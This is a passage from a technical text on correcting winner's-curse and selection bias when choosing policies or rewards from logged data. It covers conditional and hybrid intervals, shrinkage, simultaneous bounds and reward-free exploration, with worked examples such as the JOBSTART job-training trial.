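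Heavily reused benchmarks often remain useful for longer than worst-case theory predicts, as *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes. When researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* also finds that successful AI research agents tend to stick to simple strategies, which limits how closely they can fit a test set. These results are less reassuring for the text-message log, because when a policy's margin is under a hundredth of a standard error, repeated searching mostly selects policies that scored well by chance.

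## Correcting the winner's estimate without a second log

An analyst can also use every row both to choose a policy and to estimate its value, and then correct the estimate for selection bias. This avoids splitting the rows or widening the interval to cover every candidate. Conditional inference calculates how much chance is likely to have raised the winner's estimate, given that it won. Shrinkage pulls all the estimates towards a common average.

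### The best of thirteen job-training sites

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) applied conditional inference to JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. At the Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose, people offered the training earned 6,547 dollars more than the control group over the third and fourth years. At the other 12 sites, the effect on earnings was small or unclear. The US Department of Labor then tried CET's programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was −1,135 dollars.

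Andrews and colleagues found that correcting for the winner's curse barely changed the real trial's estimate for the winning site, even though the curse was an obvious concern. When they simulated the trial with true effects set at a little over half the estimated ones, the winning site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, with a median bias of almost 2,000 dollars.

| Method | Estimated effect (dollars) | 95% interval |
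|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 6,547 | 3,615 to 9,479 |
| Conditional | 6,544 | 3,485 to 9,478 |
| Hybrid | 6,545 | 3,420 to 9,538 |
| Simultaneous over all 13 sites | 6,547 | 2,232 to 10,862 |

The second-best site, in Atlanta, had an estimate of 2,093 dollars, about three of CET's standard errors below CET's estimate, so CET did not need much luck to win. If the true effect had been the same at the new sites, the second study should have found an effect between 2,531 and 10,529 dollars, according to the hybrid method. Andrews and colleagues therefore conclude that the true effects differed, perhaps because the new sites lacked CET's close links with local employers. They reconstructed the trial's standard errors from its reported significance levels, but their conclusion would change only if the standard errors were at least 1.72 times as large.

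### Conditioning on the win

Suppose policies 1 and 2 have independent, normally distributed estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a standard error of 1, and policy 1 wins. Among logs with the same $x_2$ in which policy 1 wins, $x_1$ follows a normal distribution centered on policy 1's true value $\mu$, with everything below $x_2$ cut off.

The conditional estimate is the value of $\mu$ that would put the observed $x_1$ at the median of this truncated distribution:

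$$\frac{1-\Phi(x_1-\mu)}{1-\Phi(x_2-\mu)}=\frac12 .$$

The estimate computed with ½ is too high in half of the logs in which policy 1 wins and too low in the other half. Replacing ½ with 0.025 gives the lower end of a 95% interval, and 0.975 gives the upper end. With more than two independent policies, the cut-off is the runner-up's score.

| Estimates | Uncorrected | Conditional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
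| 2.1 and 2.0 | 2.1 (0.1 to 4.1) | −4.7 (−34.8 to 3.1) | −0.8 (−0.9 to 3.2) |
| 3.0 and 2.0 | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.0) | 2.7 (−0.9 to 4.9) | 2.7 (0.1 to 5.0) |
| 5.0 and 0.0 | 5.0 (3.04 to 6.96) | 5.0 (3.04 to 6.96) | 5.0 (3.02 to 6.98) |

When the estimates are 5 and 0, the cut-off removes almost none of the distribution, so the corrected estimate stays very close to 5. When they are 2.1 and 2.0, the corrected estimate is −4.7, although neither policy scored below 2. If $\mu$ were 2, a winning score would typically exceed the cut-off by about 0.67. A margin of only 0.1 is typical when $\mu$ is far below the cut-off, where the tail falls steeply. Very low values of $\mu$ all produce small margins, so the data hardly limit how low $\mu$ could be, and the interval is 38 standard errors wide. Two equally good policies have estimates this close in about 6% of logs.

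The correction applies to the rule "choose the higher score". Switching to policy 2 because its 2.0 now looks better than −4.7 would follow a different rule. Andrews and colleagues point out that changing the choice after seeing the corrected numbers creates a new rule, which needs its own correction.

Scoring both policies on the same log makes the problem milder, because errors they share don't affect which one wins. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, the correction depends on the adjusted margin $(x_1-x_2)/(1-\rho)$. With estimates of 2.1 and 2.0 and a correlation of 0.9, the adjusted margin is 1 instead of 0.1. The corrected estimate is then 1.8, with an interval from −1.8 to 4.0.

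### Limiting the width

The hybrid method combines the conditional correction with a simultaneous interval:

1. Compute a simultaneous interval that covers all the policies' true values with 99.5% probability. For two independent policies, it extends 3.02 standard errors each way.
2. Repeat the conditional calculation on the assumption that the winner's true value lies in its simultaneous interval. This also cuts off the normal distribution 3.02 standard errors above and below $\mu$.
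3. Use a confidence level of about 95.5% instead of 95%, to allow for the 0.5% chance that the first step fails.

For estimates of 2.1 and 2.0, this shortens the interval from 38 standard errors to about 4. The corrected estimate of −0.8 is still a poor guide to the winner's value, because it is close to the lowest value the first step allows.

In exchange, the hybrid interval's guarantee holds only on average over the possible winners, while the conditional interval's holds for each one separately. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2022), in slides also titled *Inference on Winners*, illustrate the difference with a trial of a new treatment against an existing one. If the new treatment rarely wins, an interval can contain the true value in 95% of all trials and still miss it in most of the trials that recommend the new treatment. Someone who would act only on such a recommendation needs the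 conditional guarantee. For other cases, Andrews et al. suggest the hybrid.

The two methods differ most when many options have similar estimates. In their other main application, Andrews and colleagues looked at 50 American areas. In each, they selected the third of neighbourhoods where children from poor families had gone on to earn the most, and compared them with the neighbourhoods where families receiving housing vouchers lived. The average uncorrected advantage was 12.25 percentile points of adult income, while the hybrid estimate was 10.27 and the conditional one 8.19. The hybrid intervals were about 3.5 points wide on average and the conditional ones about 20. Hybrid intervals excluded zero in all 50 areas, but conditional intervals in only 28.

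### Shrinking every estimate

Conditional inference makes no assumption about how large the true values are likely to be. An analyst who knows something about this can use it. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, as Berman and colleagues describe it, replaces each estimate $x$ with a weighted average of the estimate and a prior mean $m$:

$$\hat v=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)m,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

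Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of true values across policies and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimate's error. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, $\hat v$ is the posterior mean, which is the average true value of policies with the same estimate.

Suppose a site's policies have true click rates that vary around 4.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 points. Then $\alpha$ is 0.5, and an estimate of 4.25% shrinks to a posterior mean of 4.125%. With ten policies, the highest estimate averages 4.22%, but the winner's true rate averages 4.11%. The winner's posterior mean also averages 4.11%, so it does not overstate the true rate on average.

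The posterior mean needs no further correction because it already takes all the data into account. Anyone who has the estimates can see which policy won, so learning that it won adds no information. This holds for any way of picking a policy from the data, but only on average over true values drawn from the prior.

Shrinkage can also change which policy ranks first. With the same prior, an estimate of 4.4% with a standard error of 0.3 points shrinks to 4.04%, while one of 4.2% with a standard error of 0.05 points shrinks to 4.16%. Like ranking by a lower bound, shrinkage guards against choosing a policy because of a few heavily weighted rows.

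A wrong prior biases the winner's estimate up or down. If all ten policies have a true click rate of 4.0%, shrinking by half still leaves the winner's estimate 0.08 points too high on average. If the policies' true click rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 points instead of 0.1, the same shrinkage makes the estimate about 0.2 points too low on average.

Analysts often estimate the prior from the data, a method called empirical Bayes. For the 13 JOBSTART sites, this gives a prior mean of 776 dollars and a standard deviation of about 1,160. With this prior, the estimate for CET falls from 6,547 dollars to about 2,950, whereas the conditional correction lowered it by only 3 dollars. The conditional method uses the other sites' results only as estimates that CET's had to exceed, while shrinkage also uses them as evidence about how well such training usually works.

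The lower estimate would make the failure at the new sites less puzzling. It is about 2.5 standard errors above the result for all 12 new sites, but only 1.6 above the result for the four that copied CET's programme most closely. But CET's original estimate is three standard deviations from the mean of the fitted distribution, which would be unusual if CET were an ordinary site, and CET had also done well in a separate trial. If CET was truly exceptional, a normal prior shrinks its estimate too much, and 13 sites are too few to tell whether it was.

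In simulations based on the neighbourhood data, empirical Bayes estimates usually had the smallest typical error of the four estimators that Andrews and colleagues compared. But their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time in some areas and over 80% in others. Coverage was worse where a normal distribution fitted the true values badly. Shrinkage can therefore forecast the winner's value well even when its intervals are unreliable.

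### When a correction is worth its cost

A correction that reduces bias can increase variance, which may leave a company unable to tell whether a new policy beats its current one. In the two-arm simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected estimate did best on every criterion when the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes. For smaller differences, shrinkage often had a smaller average squared error than the method they recommend, which is to split the data and swap the halves.

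They also simulated experiments with up to ten arms, calibrated to data from Optimizely, a company that runs A/B tests for websites. Many of the simulated changes had little or no effect, and shrinkage again had the lowest squared error. For confidence intervals when differences are moderate, they recommend either the hybrid method or their own, which is based on empirical likelihood. With yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks, the hybrid intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples, so their own method is safer there.

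### Ties and several winners

Near ties also make it harder to estimate the value of the best possible policy. If one policy is clearly best, the error in the highest estimate is the error in that policy's estimate, which is roughly normal in a large log. If two policies tie for best, the highest estimate is the larger of two noisy estimates of the same value, so its error is no longer normal. The standard bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on random resamples of the log's rows, gets the distribution of this error wrong.

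Wei (2026), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, works out when this happens for policies that make sequences of decisions. The usual theory fails unless the tied policies' estimates respond identically to changes in the data, as they do when two policies differ only in situations that never arise. Wei's method updates the learned policy as it works through the logged episodes, so the policy being scored doesn't depend on the episodes used to score it. The method stays valid under ties but is less precise when there is a single best policy. Replacing the best policy with a smooth mixture of good ones doesn't generally solve the problem.

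Wei applies the method to Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. A trial randomly assigned users each day to no notification, a standard one or a new one, and recorded whether they opened the app in the next hour. For many users, two of these options may be about equally good, so ties are a practical concern.

The empirical-likelihood method of Berman and colleagues first tests whether the treatments are tied, then picks a cut-off for the interval. Its guarantee assumes that the gap between the treatments stays fixed as the data grow, so it can fail when that gap is about as large as the noise. Andrews and colleagues prove that their intervals are reliable in large samples, however close the policies are.

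The analyst can also report a leading group of policies instead of a single winner. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates*, suggest including every policy whose estimate is within a margin proportional to $n^{-1/4}$ of the estimate for the lowest-ranked policy the analyst planned to report. The margin shrinks more slowly than the standard errors, which are proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, so in a large enough log the group includes all policies tied with the lowest-ranked one.

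Reporting several winners requires a correction for each. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, make conditional intervals shorter by adding a little randomness to the choice. For a single winner, their method picks policy $j$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{x_j}{t\,s}\Big),\qquad t=\frac{q}{\ln K},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $K$ scores. The analyst sets $q$, the largest acceptable average loss in score, measured in units of $s$. With ten policies and $q=0.1$, a policy that leads the runner-up by $0.1s$ is ten times as likely to be chosen.

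The conditional calculation multiplies the normal distribution by this known probability of selection. A score just below the runner-up's still had some chance of winning, so the distribution has no sharp cut-off. In a simulation by Bakshi and colleagues, the older conditional intervals were about six times as long as the new ones, and splitting the data led to clearly worse choices. This noise is much weaker than the noise in the text-message study because it is scaled to the differences between the scores. With only two policies, however, $s$ is half the gap between their scores. The method then almost always picks the higher score, however small the gap, so it helps little with a near tie.

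### Training the reward model on the same rows

These corrections all assume that each policy's estimate was centred on the truth before anyone picked a winner, so they don't remove systematic errors in a fitted outcome model, which matter greatly in refugee placement. Fitting a reward model and computing a doubly robust estimate on the same rows can break this assumption, because the model partly memorises each row's reward and its errors on those rows are then too small to correct the estimate properly.

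Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction*, show that the resulting bias can persist in a large log if the number of context variables grows with the number of rows. In their simplest example, every visit earns the same reward $c$ and the logging policy itself is the candidate. After one training step of size $\eta$, with $K$ actions and $\phi$ rows per variable, the estimate is off by

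$$-\frac{\eta c(K-1)}{\phi}.$$

With a reward of 1, two actions, a step size of 0.1 and two rows per variable, the estimate settles at 0.95 instead of 1.

The Onsager correction calculates how much each row influenced the model's prediction for that same row and removes that influence. In a simulation with 2,048 variables and 4,096 rows, it cut the bias from 0.0149 to 0.0006. Its typical error was 0.0183, about the same as the 0.0185 from fitting the model ten times on different parts of the data, but it was much faster.

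The proof requires that contexts follow a normal distribution, that the logging probabilities are known and don't depend on the context, and that the candidate policy is chosen independently of the log. The method therefore removes the need to split the data when fitting the reward model, but it doesn't remove the bias from picking the best of many policies. A conditional correction for that bias would require knowing how the new estimates vary from log to log, which Jain and colleagues leave to future work.

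### Searches over rewards

Conditional and hybrid corrections require the exact rule that picked the winner, because the rule determines where to cut off the distribution. The formulas of Andrews and colleagues apply to any search that scores each option on a fixed list and picks the highest-scoring one, as long as the scores are roughly normal. The scores would not be roughly normal with an effective sample size of two, as in the ventilator study.

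| Search | Do the formulas apply? |
|---|---|
| Largest $z$-score among 20 rewards listed beforehand | Yes |
| Largest $z$-score among all pairs of 10 policies and 5 rewards | Yes, with 50 options |
| Best weighting of clicks and complaints from a fixed grid | Yes, unless the grid is so fine that neighbouring scores are almost identical |
| Choose the policy with the most clicks, then report its complaints | Yes |
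| Highest retention among policies that meet a cost limit | Not directly; the analyst has to derive the cut-off for this rule |
| Read the results, then write a reward | No |

A common use of post-hoc rewards is to choose a policy by its estimated clicks and then report its estimated complaints. The winner's curse affects the complaint estimate only to the extent that its errors are correlated with the errors in the click estimates. If they are uncorrelated, the complaint estimate needs no correction.

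Suppose an analyst lists 20 rewards, tests one policy under each, and finds that the two largest $z$-scores are 2.4 and 1.9. If the errors are independent, the conditional estimate for the winner is 1.3, with an interval from −5.1 to 4.2. The uncorrected interval ran from 0.4 to 4.4, so the gain was significant only before the correction.

While reading the results, the analyst notices that complaints fell and writes a 21st reward, which has a $z$-score of 2.6. Applying the same correction to all 21 would be wrong, because it treats the last reward as if it had been on the list from the start. If newsletter sign-ups had risen instead, the analyst might have written a reward for those. A correct cut-off depends on every reward the analyst would have written if the log had come out differently, and nobody can list them. An adaptive tuning program has no fixed list either, but someone could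 rerun it on altered logs.

Simultaneous intervals don't require a selection rule, but they do require a list of every reward the analyst might have picked. Shrinkage requires neither, but it does require a prior that suits rewards people invent after looking at results. An analyst who also chooses the prior after looking at results can easily pick one that barely shrinks the favoured reward. A company could avoid this by estimating the prior from the gains its earlier post-hoc rewards showed when retested on new logs.

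## Guarantees that cover rewards not yet written

A simultaneous bound can cover rewards nobody has listed, as long as they all share a known form. An analyst can then read the results, write a new reward of that form and still have a valid interval for it. The more freedom the form allows, the wider the interval has to be.

### Weighted sums of a few outcomes

Suppose every reward an analyst might write is a weighted sum of $k$ recorded features, such as clicks, complaints and reading time. A fixed policy's value under weights $w$ is $w\cdot\mu$, where $\mu$ is the vector of the policy's feature expectations, its average total of each feature. If the estimate $\hat\mu$ has roughly normal errors with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the standard error of the estimated value is $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$.

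Someone who has seen the log could pick the weights with the largest error, measured in standard errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, even that choice can't exceed a limit that doesn't depend on $w$:

$$\frac{|w\cdot(\hat\mu-\mu)|}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\;\le\;\sqrt{(\hat\mu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\mu-\mu)} .$$

The square of the right-hand side is a sum of $k$ squared independent standard normal variables, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. Let $c_k^2$ be the 95th percentile of that distribution. The values of $\mu$ that keep the right-hand side below $c_k$ form an ellipsoid around $\hat\mu$, and this joint confidence region contains the true feature expectations in 95% of logs. In all of those logs,

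$$w\cdot\hat\mu-c_k\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\;\le\;V_w(\pi)\;\le\;w\cdot\hat\mu+c_k\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\quad\text{for every } w .$$

This is Scheffé's method. The last column below gives the list length at which Bonferroni starts to need a larger multiplier than the region does.

| Features | Multiplier $c_k$ | Data needed, relative to one fixed reward | Region is cheaper from about |
|---|---|---|---|
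| 1 | 1.96 | 1.0 | – |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.6 | 4 listed rewards |
| 3 | 2.80 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 2.9 | 57 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 4.8 | 2,700 |

Bonferroni over 100 listed rewards requires 3.48 standard errors. With three features, covering every possible weighting requires fewer, because Bonferroni ignores correlation and 100 weightings of three features can't have 100 unrelated errors. With ten features, covering every weighting requires 4.28, so Bonferroni over the list gives narrower intervals. An analyst with a list can also simulate the errors together, as the sup-t bound does, and the multiplier will never exceed $c_k$.

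The region lets people settle a disagreement about weights after seeing the results. Suppose a candidate policy is estimated to produce 2.0 more clicks (standard error 0.5) and 0.2 more complaints (standard error 0.1) per 1,000 visits than the existing policy, with independent errors. The reward is one point per click minus a penalty per complaint, so the estimated gain is positive for any penalty below 10 points. With the two-feature multiplier, the lower bound on the gain is positive for penalties up to 2.9, and the editors can choose any penalty in that range after seeing the results and still claim an improvement. If they had fixed the penalty beforehand, they could have used the ordinary 95% interval, whose lower bound is positive for penalties up to 3.8.

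In the text-message study, the company could instead add up separate bounds for retention and cost. This gives narrower bounds for rewards that depend on one feature. With ten features, the Bonferroni multiplier is 2.81 for each, compared with 4.28 for the region. The added bounds are wider for mixtures, because they allow for every error taking its worst value at once. For an equal mixture of ten independent, equally noisy features, they are about twice as wide as the region's.

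A region covers one policy, which the analyst must choose without looking at the log. For 100 policies, dividing the allowed error among their regions raises the three-feature multiplier from 2.80 to 4.21. The ventilator search trains a new policy for each weighting, so it would need a bound over every policy the training could produce.

### Any reward in a small system

If a system has a limited number of states, the analyst can count visits to each state as a separate feature. When a policy takes one fixed action in each state, any reward is a weighted sum of these counts. With 1,000 states, the multiplier $c_k$ is about 33. The data needed for an interval of a given width grow with the square of $c_k$, and so roughly in proportion to the number of states.

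Ming Yin and Yu-Xiang Wang prove a similar result in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and theirs also covers the choice of a policy for each reward. They start by fitting a transition model from counts:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\text{times } (s,a) \text{ led to } s'}{\text{times } (s,a) \text{ occurred}} .$$

If an action never occurs in some state in the data, the model assigns every next state the same probability as a placeholder. The analyst then works backwards from the last step, adding each action's immediate reward to the average value of the states it leads to, and picks the action with the highest total in each state. For a new reward, the analyst repeats this calculation using the same transition counts.

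The accuracy depends on the rarest part of the log. Yin and Wang define $d_m$ as the smallest average probability per step of any state and action that the logging policy can produce. If the log covers all $S$ states and $A$ actions, $d_m$ is at most $1/(SA)$. The logging policy must also reach every state that some policy could reach. Let each sequence have $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, the number of logged sequences must be about

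$$\frac{H^2\log K}{d_m\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for $K$ rewards fixed in advance,}\qquad \frac{H^2S}{d_m\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for any reward at all,}$$

ignoring constants and other logarithms.

An example with one action shows why these differ so much. Suppose the action leads to each of 1,000 next states with equal probability, and the log contains it 10,000 times. If a fixed reward is 1 in 42% of the next states and 0 in the rest, the estimate of its mean has a standard error of 0.005. For 50 such rewards, the Bonferroni error bound is 0.016 for each.

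Now suppose an analyst looks at the counts and writes a reward that equals 1 in every next state that came up more than the expected ten times, and 0 in the others. About 42% of the states qualify, so the true value is about 0.42. But those states account for 54% of the logged transitions, so the estimate is about 25 standard errors too high. This error is the sum of chance overestimates in hundreds of probabilities. Preventing it requires enough data to make the total error across all 1,000 probabilities small, so the required data grow with $S$. A reward fixed beforehand can't depend on which states were overcounted. Each reward on a list fixed beforehand adds only a small chance of a large error, so the required data grow with the logarithm of the list's length.

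The full theorems have $\log(HSA/\delta)+\log K$ in place of $\log K$, and $S\log(HSA/\delta)$ in place of $S$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The table applies them to 1,000 states, 25 actions, 18 steps and a 5% chance of failure, assuming that their unspecified constants are equal.

| Rewards covered | Data needed, relative to one fixed reward |
|---|---|
| 50, fixed in advance | 1.24 |
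| A grid of ten weights with 20 settings each, fixed in advance | 2.9 |
| Any reward | 1,000 |

Covering any reward therefore takes about 800 times as much data as covering 50 rewards. The simplified rates, which omit the other logarithms, give a ratio of about 256.

The rate that requires fewer samples holds only for a list of rewards written without looking at the log. It therefore doesn't cover the reward built from the lucky states, even if that reward is added to the list as number 51. It also doesn't cover sepsis rewards taken from earlier papers on the same MIMIC patients, because those papers had already used the data.

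The grid in the table contains about $10^{13}$ rewards, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 30. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that two rewards which are close in every state and action give any policy nearly the same value. A guarantee for every point on a fine grid therefore extends, with a small extra error, to the rewards in between. An analyst who specifies a formula with ten adjustable weights before seeing the log can tune the weights afterwards with only a modestly wider error bound.

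Choosing among policies can also introduce the factor $S$, even with a single known reward. Yin and Wang prove that no method based on a fitted transition model can accurately estimate every policy's value without it. A policy determines the action in each next state, and therefore which of those states have high value, so a search over all policies can exploit the counts much as a search over rewards can. However, an analyst who fixes the reward and evaluates only policies whose estimated values are within about $\sqrt{H/S}$ of the highest can avoid the factor.

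### When the log only samples the reward

Both rates assume that once the reward is written, its average for each state and action is known exactly. A penalty for high lactate meets this condition if lactate is part of the state, but a reward for clicks doesn't, because the analyst has to estimate click rates from the log.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when a learner sees $N$ rewards only through noisy samples, the required data grow with $\log N$, even if the learner already knows all the transition probabilities. No finite log can therefore cover an unlimited number of such rewards. Jin and colleagues argued that estimating the reward is usually not the main difficulty, since a log with enough data on every transition also has enough on the reward, but this reasoning fails when the number of rewards is unlimited.

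For example, suppose a site has shown two articles 500 times each and recorded many unrelated outcomes. For each outcome, one article succeeds 55% of the time and the other 45%. On any given outcome, the worse article has a 0.07% chance of coming out ahead in the data. With 50 outcomes, the chance of at least one wrong ranking is about 4%. With 10,000, about seven rankings will be wrong.

One way around this is to include the recorded outcome in the next state, so that "clicked" and "did not click" become separate states. The reward is then a known function of the state, and the noise becomes part of the transition model. But each additional yes-or-no outcome can double the number of states, so this works only for a few outcomes.

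### Switching from the mean to a median or a tail

An analyst may also keep the scoring rule and change how to summarise the scores. A hospital might begin with the average result and later decide that the worst tenth of patients matter more. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, cover such changes by putting a confidence band around the whole distribution of returns, where a return is the total reward from one logged sequence. They build the band as follows:

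1. Pick several return levels as key points.
2. At each key point, estimate the share of sequences whose return would be at or below it under the candidate policy. The estimate adds up the importance weights of the logged sequences that meet this condition and divides by the total number of sequences.
3. Compute a confidence interval for each share, dividing the allowed error among the key points.
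4. Extend the limits to all other levels. The share at or below a level can't fall as the level rises, so each lower limit also holds at all higher levels, and each upper limit at all lower ones.

On a graph, this produces two staircases, with the true curve somewhere between them.

Suppose a site scores each visit by reading time, capped at 120 seconds, and uses three key points.

| Key point | Interval for the share of visits at or below it |
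|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 30% to 40% |
| 30 seconds | 55% to 67% |
| 60 seconds | 80% to 90% |

The median must lie between 10 and 30 seconds, and between 10% and 20% of visits last more than a minute. The mean is lowest when each visit has the shortest time the band allows: 40% at 0 seconds, 27% at 10, 23% at 30 and 10% at 60. That gives a lower limit of 15.6 seconds, and using the longest times gives an upper limit of 49.5. The average of the shortest quarter of visits is between 0 and 10 seconds. All these statements hold whenever the band does, so the analyst can pick any of them after seeing the results.

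The interval for the mean is wide partly because three key points make very coarse steps. More key points make finer steps, but each interval must be wider. Chandak and colleagues choose the points by cross-validation. In simulations, their bounds on the mean were often about as tight as those from a method designed only for the mean. Their bounds on the variance also sometimes needed a tenth as much data as those from a specialised method. Bootstrap intervals were much tighter, but they have no guarantee, and the analyst must compute them separately for each summary.

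For single decisions, Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, give an explicit limit on the error. If $w_{\max}$ is the largest importance weight and $w_2$ the average squared weight, then with probability $1-\delta$ the estimated curve is everywhere within

$$\epsilon=\frac{4w_{\max}\ln(4/\delta)}{n}+2\sqrt{\frac{2w_2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the true one, after capping the estimate at 1. With a fair coin and a policy that always picks the same treatment, both $w_{\max}$ and $w_2$ are 2. At 95% confidence, the band then extends 7.6 percentage points each way with 13,000 rows and 0.8 points with 1.2 million. At MSN's minimum probability of 1.1%, a policy that always shows one article would need about 1.3 million rows for a band of 5 points each way.

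For scores between 0 and $D$, this error shifts the mean by at most $D\epsilon$ and the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ by at most $D\epsilon/\alpha$. With the 1.2 million rows and reading times up to 120 seconds, these bounds are about 0.9 seconds for the mean and 9 seconds for the average of the worst tenth.

The median has no comparable limit. If half the visitors leave within five seconds and the other half stay more than a minute, a tiny change in the shares can move the median from one group to the other. The band still gives an interval for the median, but that interval may hardly shrink as the log grows.

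Huang and colleagues also construct a doubly robust version, using a model of each action's reward distribution. The corrected curve can dip below 0 or slope downwards, so they replace it with its running maximum and cap the result. On one dataset with a good model, this version needed about a tenth as much data as importance sampling to reach the same error. Its proven band is still wider than importance sampling's, because the proof doesn't take the model's accuracy into account.

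A band for reading time covers any reward that depends only on reading time, such as a bonus for reading more than a minute. A reward that subtracts points for complaints needs a new band because reading time doesn't contain that information. The analyst can prepare bands for several scoring rules in advance by dividing the allowed error among them. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) presents a more flexible method, which learns a description of future visits that can be combined with any deterministic reward to estimate its return distribution. The method approximates this description with an ensemble of generative models, so the accuracy of those models limits the accuracy of the estimate for a new reward.

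### Collecting data for rewards nobody has named

A team that expects many later rewards can design the logging policy for them. Jin and colleagues' method trains policies to reach each state at each step, then collects data by choosing among these policies at random. It can leave out states that no policy reaches often, because they contribute little to any policy's value. The resulting log supports any number of rewards, including ones written in response to earlier results. Zhang and colleagues use a single learning run, in which the learner is rewarded only for trying actions it has rarely tried. The amount of data their method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rewards.

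Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, study systems whose transition probabilities can change from step to step. They prove that preparing for any reward takes at least on the order of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ sequences, which matches the number the best existing method needs. For a moderately sized class of rewards fixed in advance, the main term in the number of sequences their method needs is smaller by a factor of $S$.

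That saving is hard to obtain in practice because their bound has a second term, $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$, which is smaller than the main term only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(HS)$. With 1,000 states and 18 steps, the error must be below 1/18,000, when the total reward can be as high as 18. If an error of 1.8 is acceptable, their bound for a fixed class is only about 3% lower than their bound for any reward. The previous method with the same main term required $\varepsilon$ below about $10^{-17}$ in this example.

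Teams often know which policies they want to evaluate before they have chosen the rewards. *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (Russo and Pacchiano, 2025) presents a method that adapts data collection to the policies and a set of possible rewards, which may include every reward between 0 and 1. The method measures how much the value of the next state can differ from its average. If all possible next states are equally valuable, the learner doesn't need to know their probabilities precisely. The method therefore collects more data where the values differ most, and it updates its plan as it learns the transitions. The number of samples depends on the hardest combination of policy and reward, not on the sum over all combinations. The method was accurate in all four small simulated environments tested, while two earlier methods had mixed results.

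For single decisions, *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) proves that choosing actions uniformly at random minimises the worst-case error of importance sampling when neither the future policy nor the reward is known. However, uniform logging can need far more data than a targeted log. The paper simulates a site with 10,000 possible recommendations and a candidate policy that chooses among the ten best. When the logging policy used only the ten recommendations with the highest predicted rewards, 1,000 rows gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 rows from uniform logging. But a new reward could easily lead to a policy that favours some of the other 9,990 recommendations, and a log limited to ten has no overlap with such a policy.

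If the team knows roughly which policies it may want to test, Douglas and colleagues recommend a compromise logging policy based on each action's average squared probability under those policies. Suppose nine of ten equally likely future policies always show article A, the tenth always shows B, and both articles have the same click rate. The best logging policy shows A 75% of the time and B 25%, even though only 10% of the future policies show B. A team could apply this method to the policies it would want under several different rewards, and reserve some traffic for uniform choices in case a later reward leads it to test other policies.

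### Where the assumptions fail

Large systems have far too many states for the guarantees based on counting. On a news site, the combination of location, reading history and available articles may never repeat, so most states occur only once and the counts are almost useless for predicting what happens next. Even a simplified system can be too large. Komorowski's sepsis model has 750 states, 25 actions and 18 steps. If the log covered all combinations equally and the theorem's constant were 1, finding a policy within 10% of the maximum total reward would take about 29 million admissions for one fixed reward and 22 billion for any reward, but the team had 17,083. Real problems can need less data than these worst-case estimates, but the guarantee would not apply to a log of that size.

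Grouping similar states reduces the numbers but adds an error that the bounds don't include. Patients in the same group may respond differently to a treatment, and the mix of patients in a group can change under a new policy. A later reward may also depend on a difference between patients in the same group. For example, if a group contains patients with high and low lactate, a penalty for high lactate is no longer a known function of the state.

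Features can replace states, as they do in the joint region for weighted sums, where the analyst can check from the formula whether a new reward is a weighted sum of the recorded features. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that guarantees for methods that also use features to model long-term values require more: both rewards and transitions must be linear in known features. Applying these guarantees to arbitrary features from a neural network can create false confidence, according to Steier, who suggests fitting value functions and checking whether their one-step prediction errors on held-out data grow with the number of steps, a sign that the features don't fit.

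For learned features, *TD-JEPA* (2025) bounds the evaluation error for every reward up to a fixed size, but the bound is proportional to how badly the features approximate the policies' true future visits. In a large system, nobody knows those visits, so an analyst can't turn the bound into a reliable interval for a new reward.

The distribution bands can be computed without modelling states, but they require the logging probabilities. For hospital records, these probabilities must be estimated, and an error can move the whole band away from the truth. The bands also rely on importance weights, so they could easily be too wide to be useful for an 18-step treatment policy.

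Systems also change after the log ends. If the analyst can limit how far the distribution of returns will shift, Chandak and colleagues widen the band by that amount. If the shift could be up to 5 percentage points at any level, an interval of 30% to 40% becomes 25% to 45%. The analyst can't get that limit from the old log and needs newer data or knowledge of the system.

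## Refugee placement: large estimated gains where the true gain is zero

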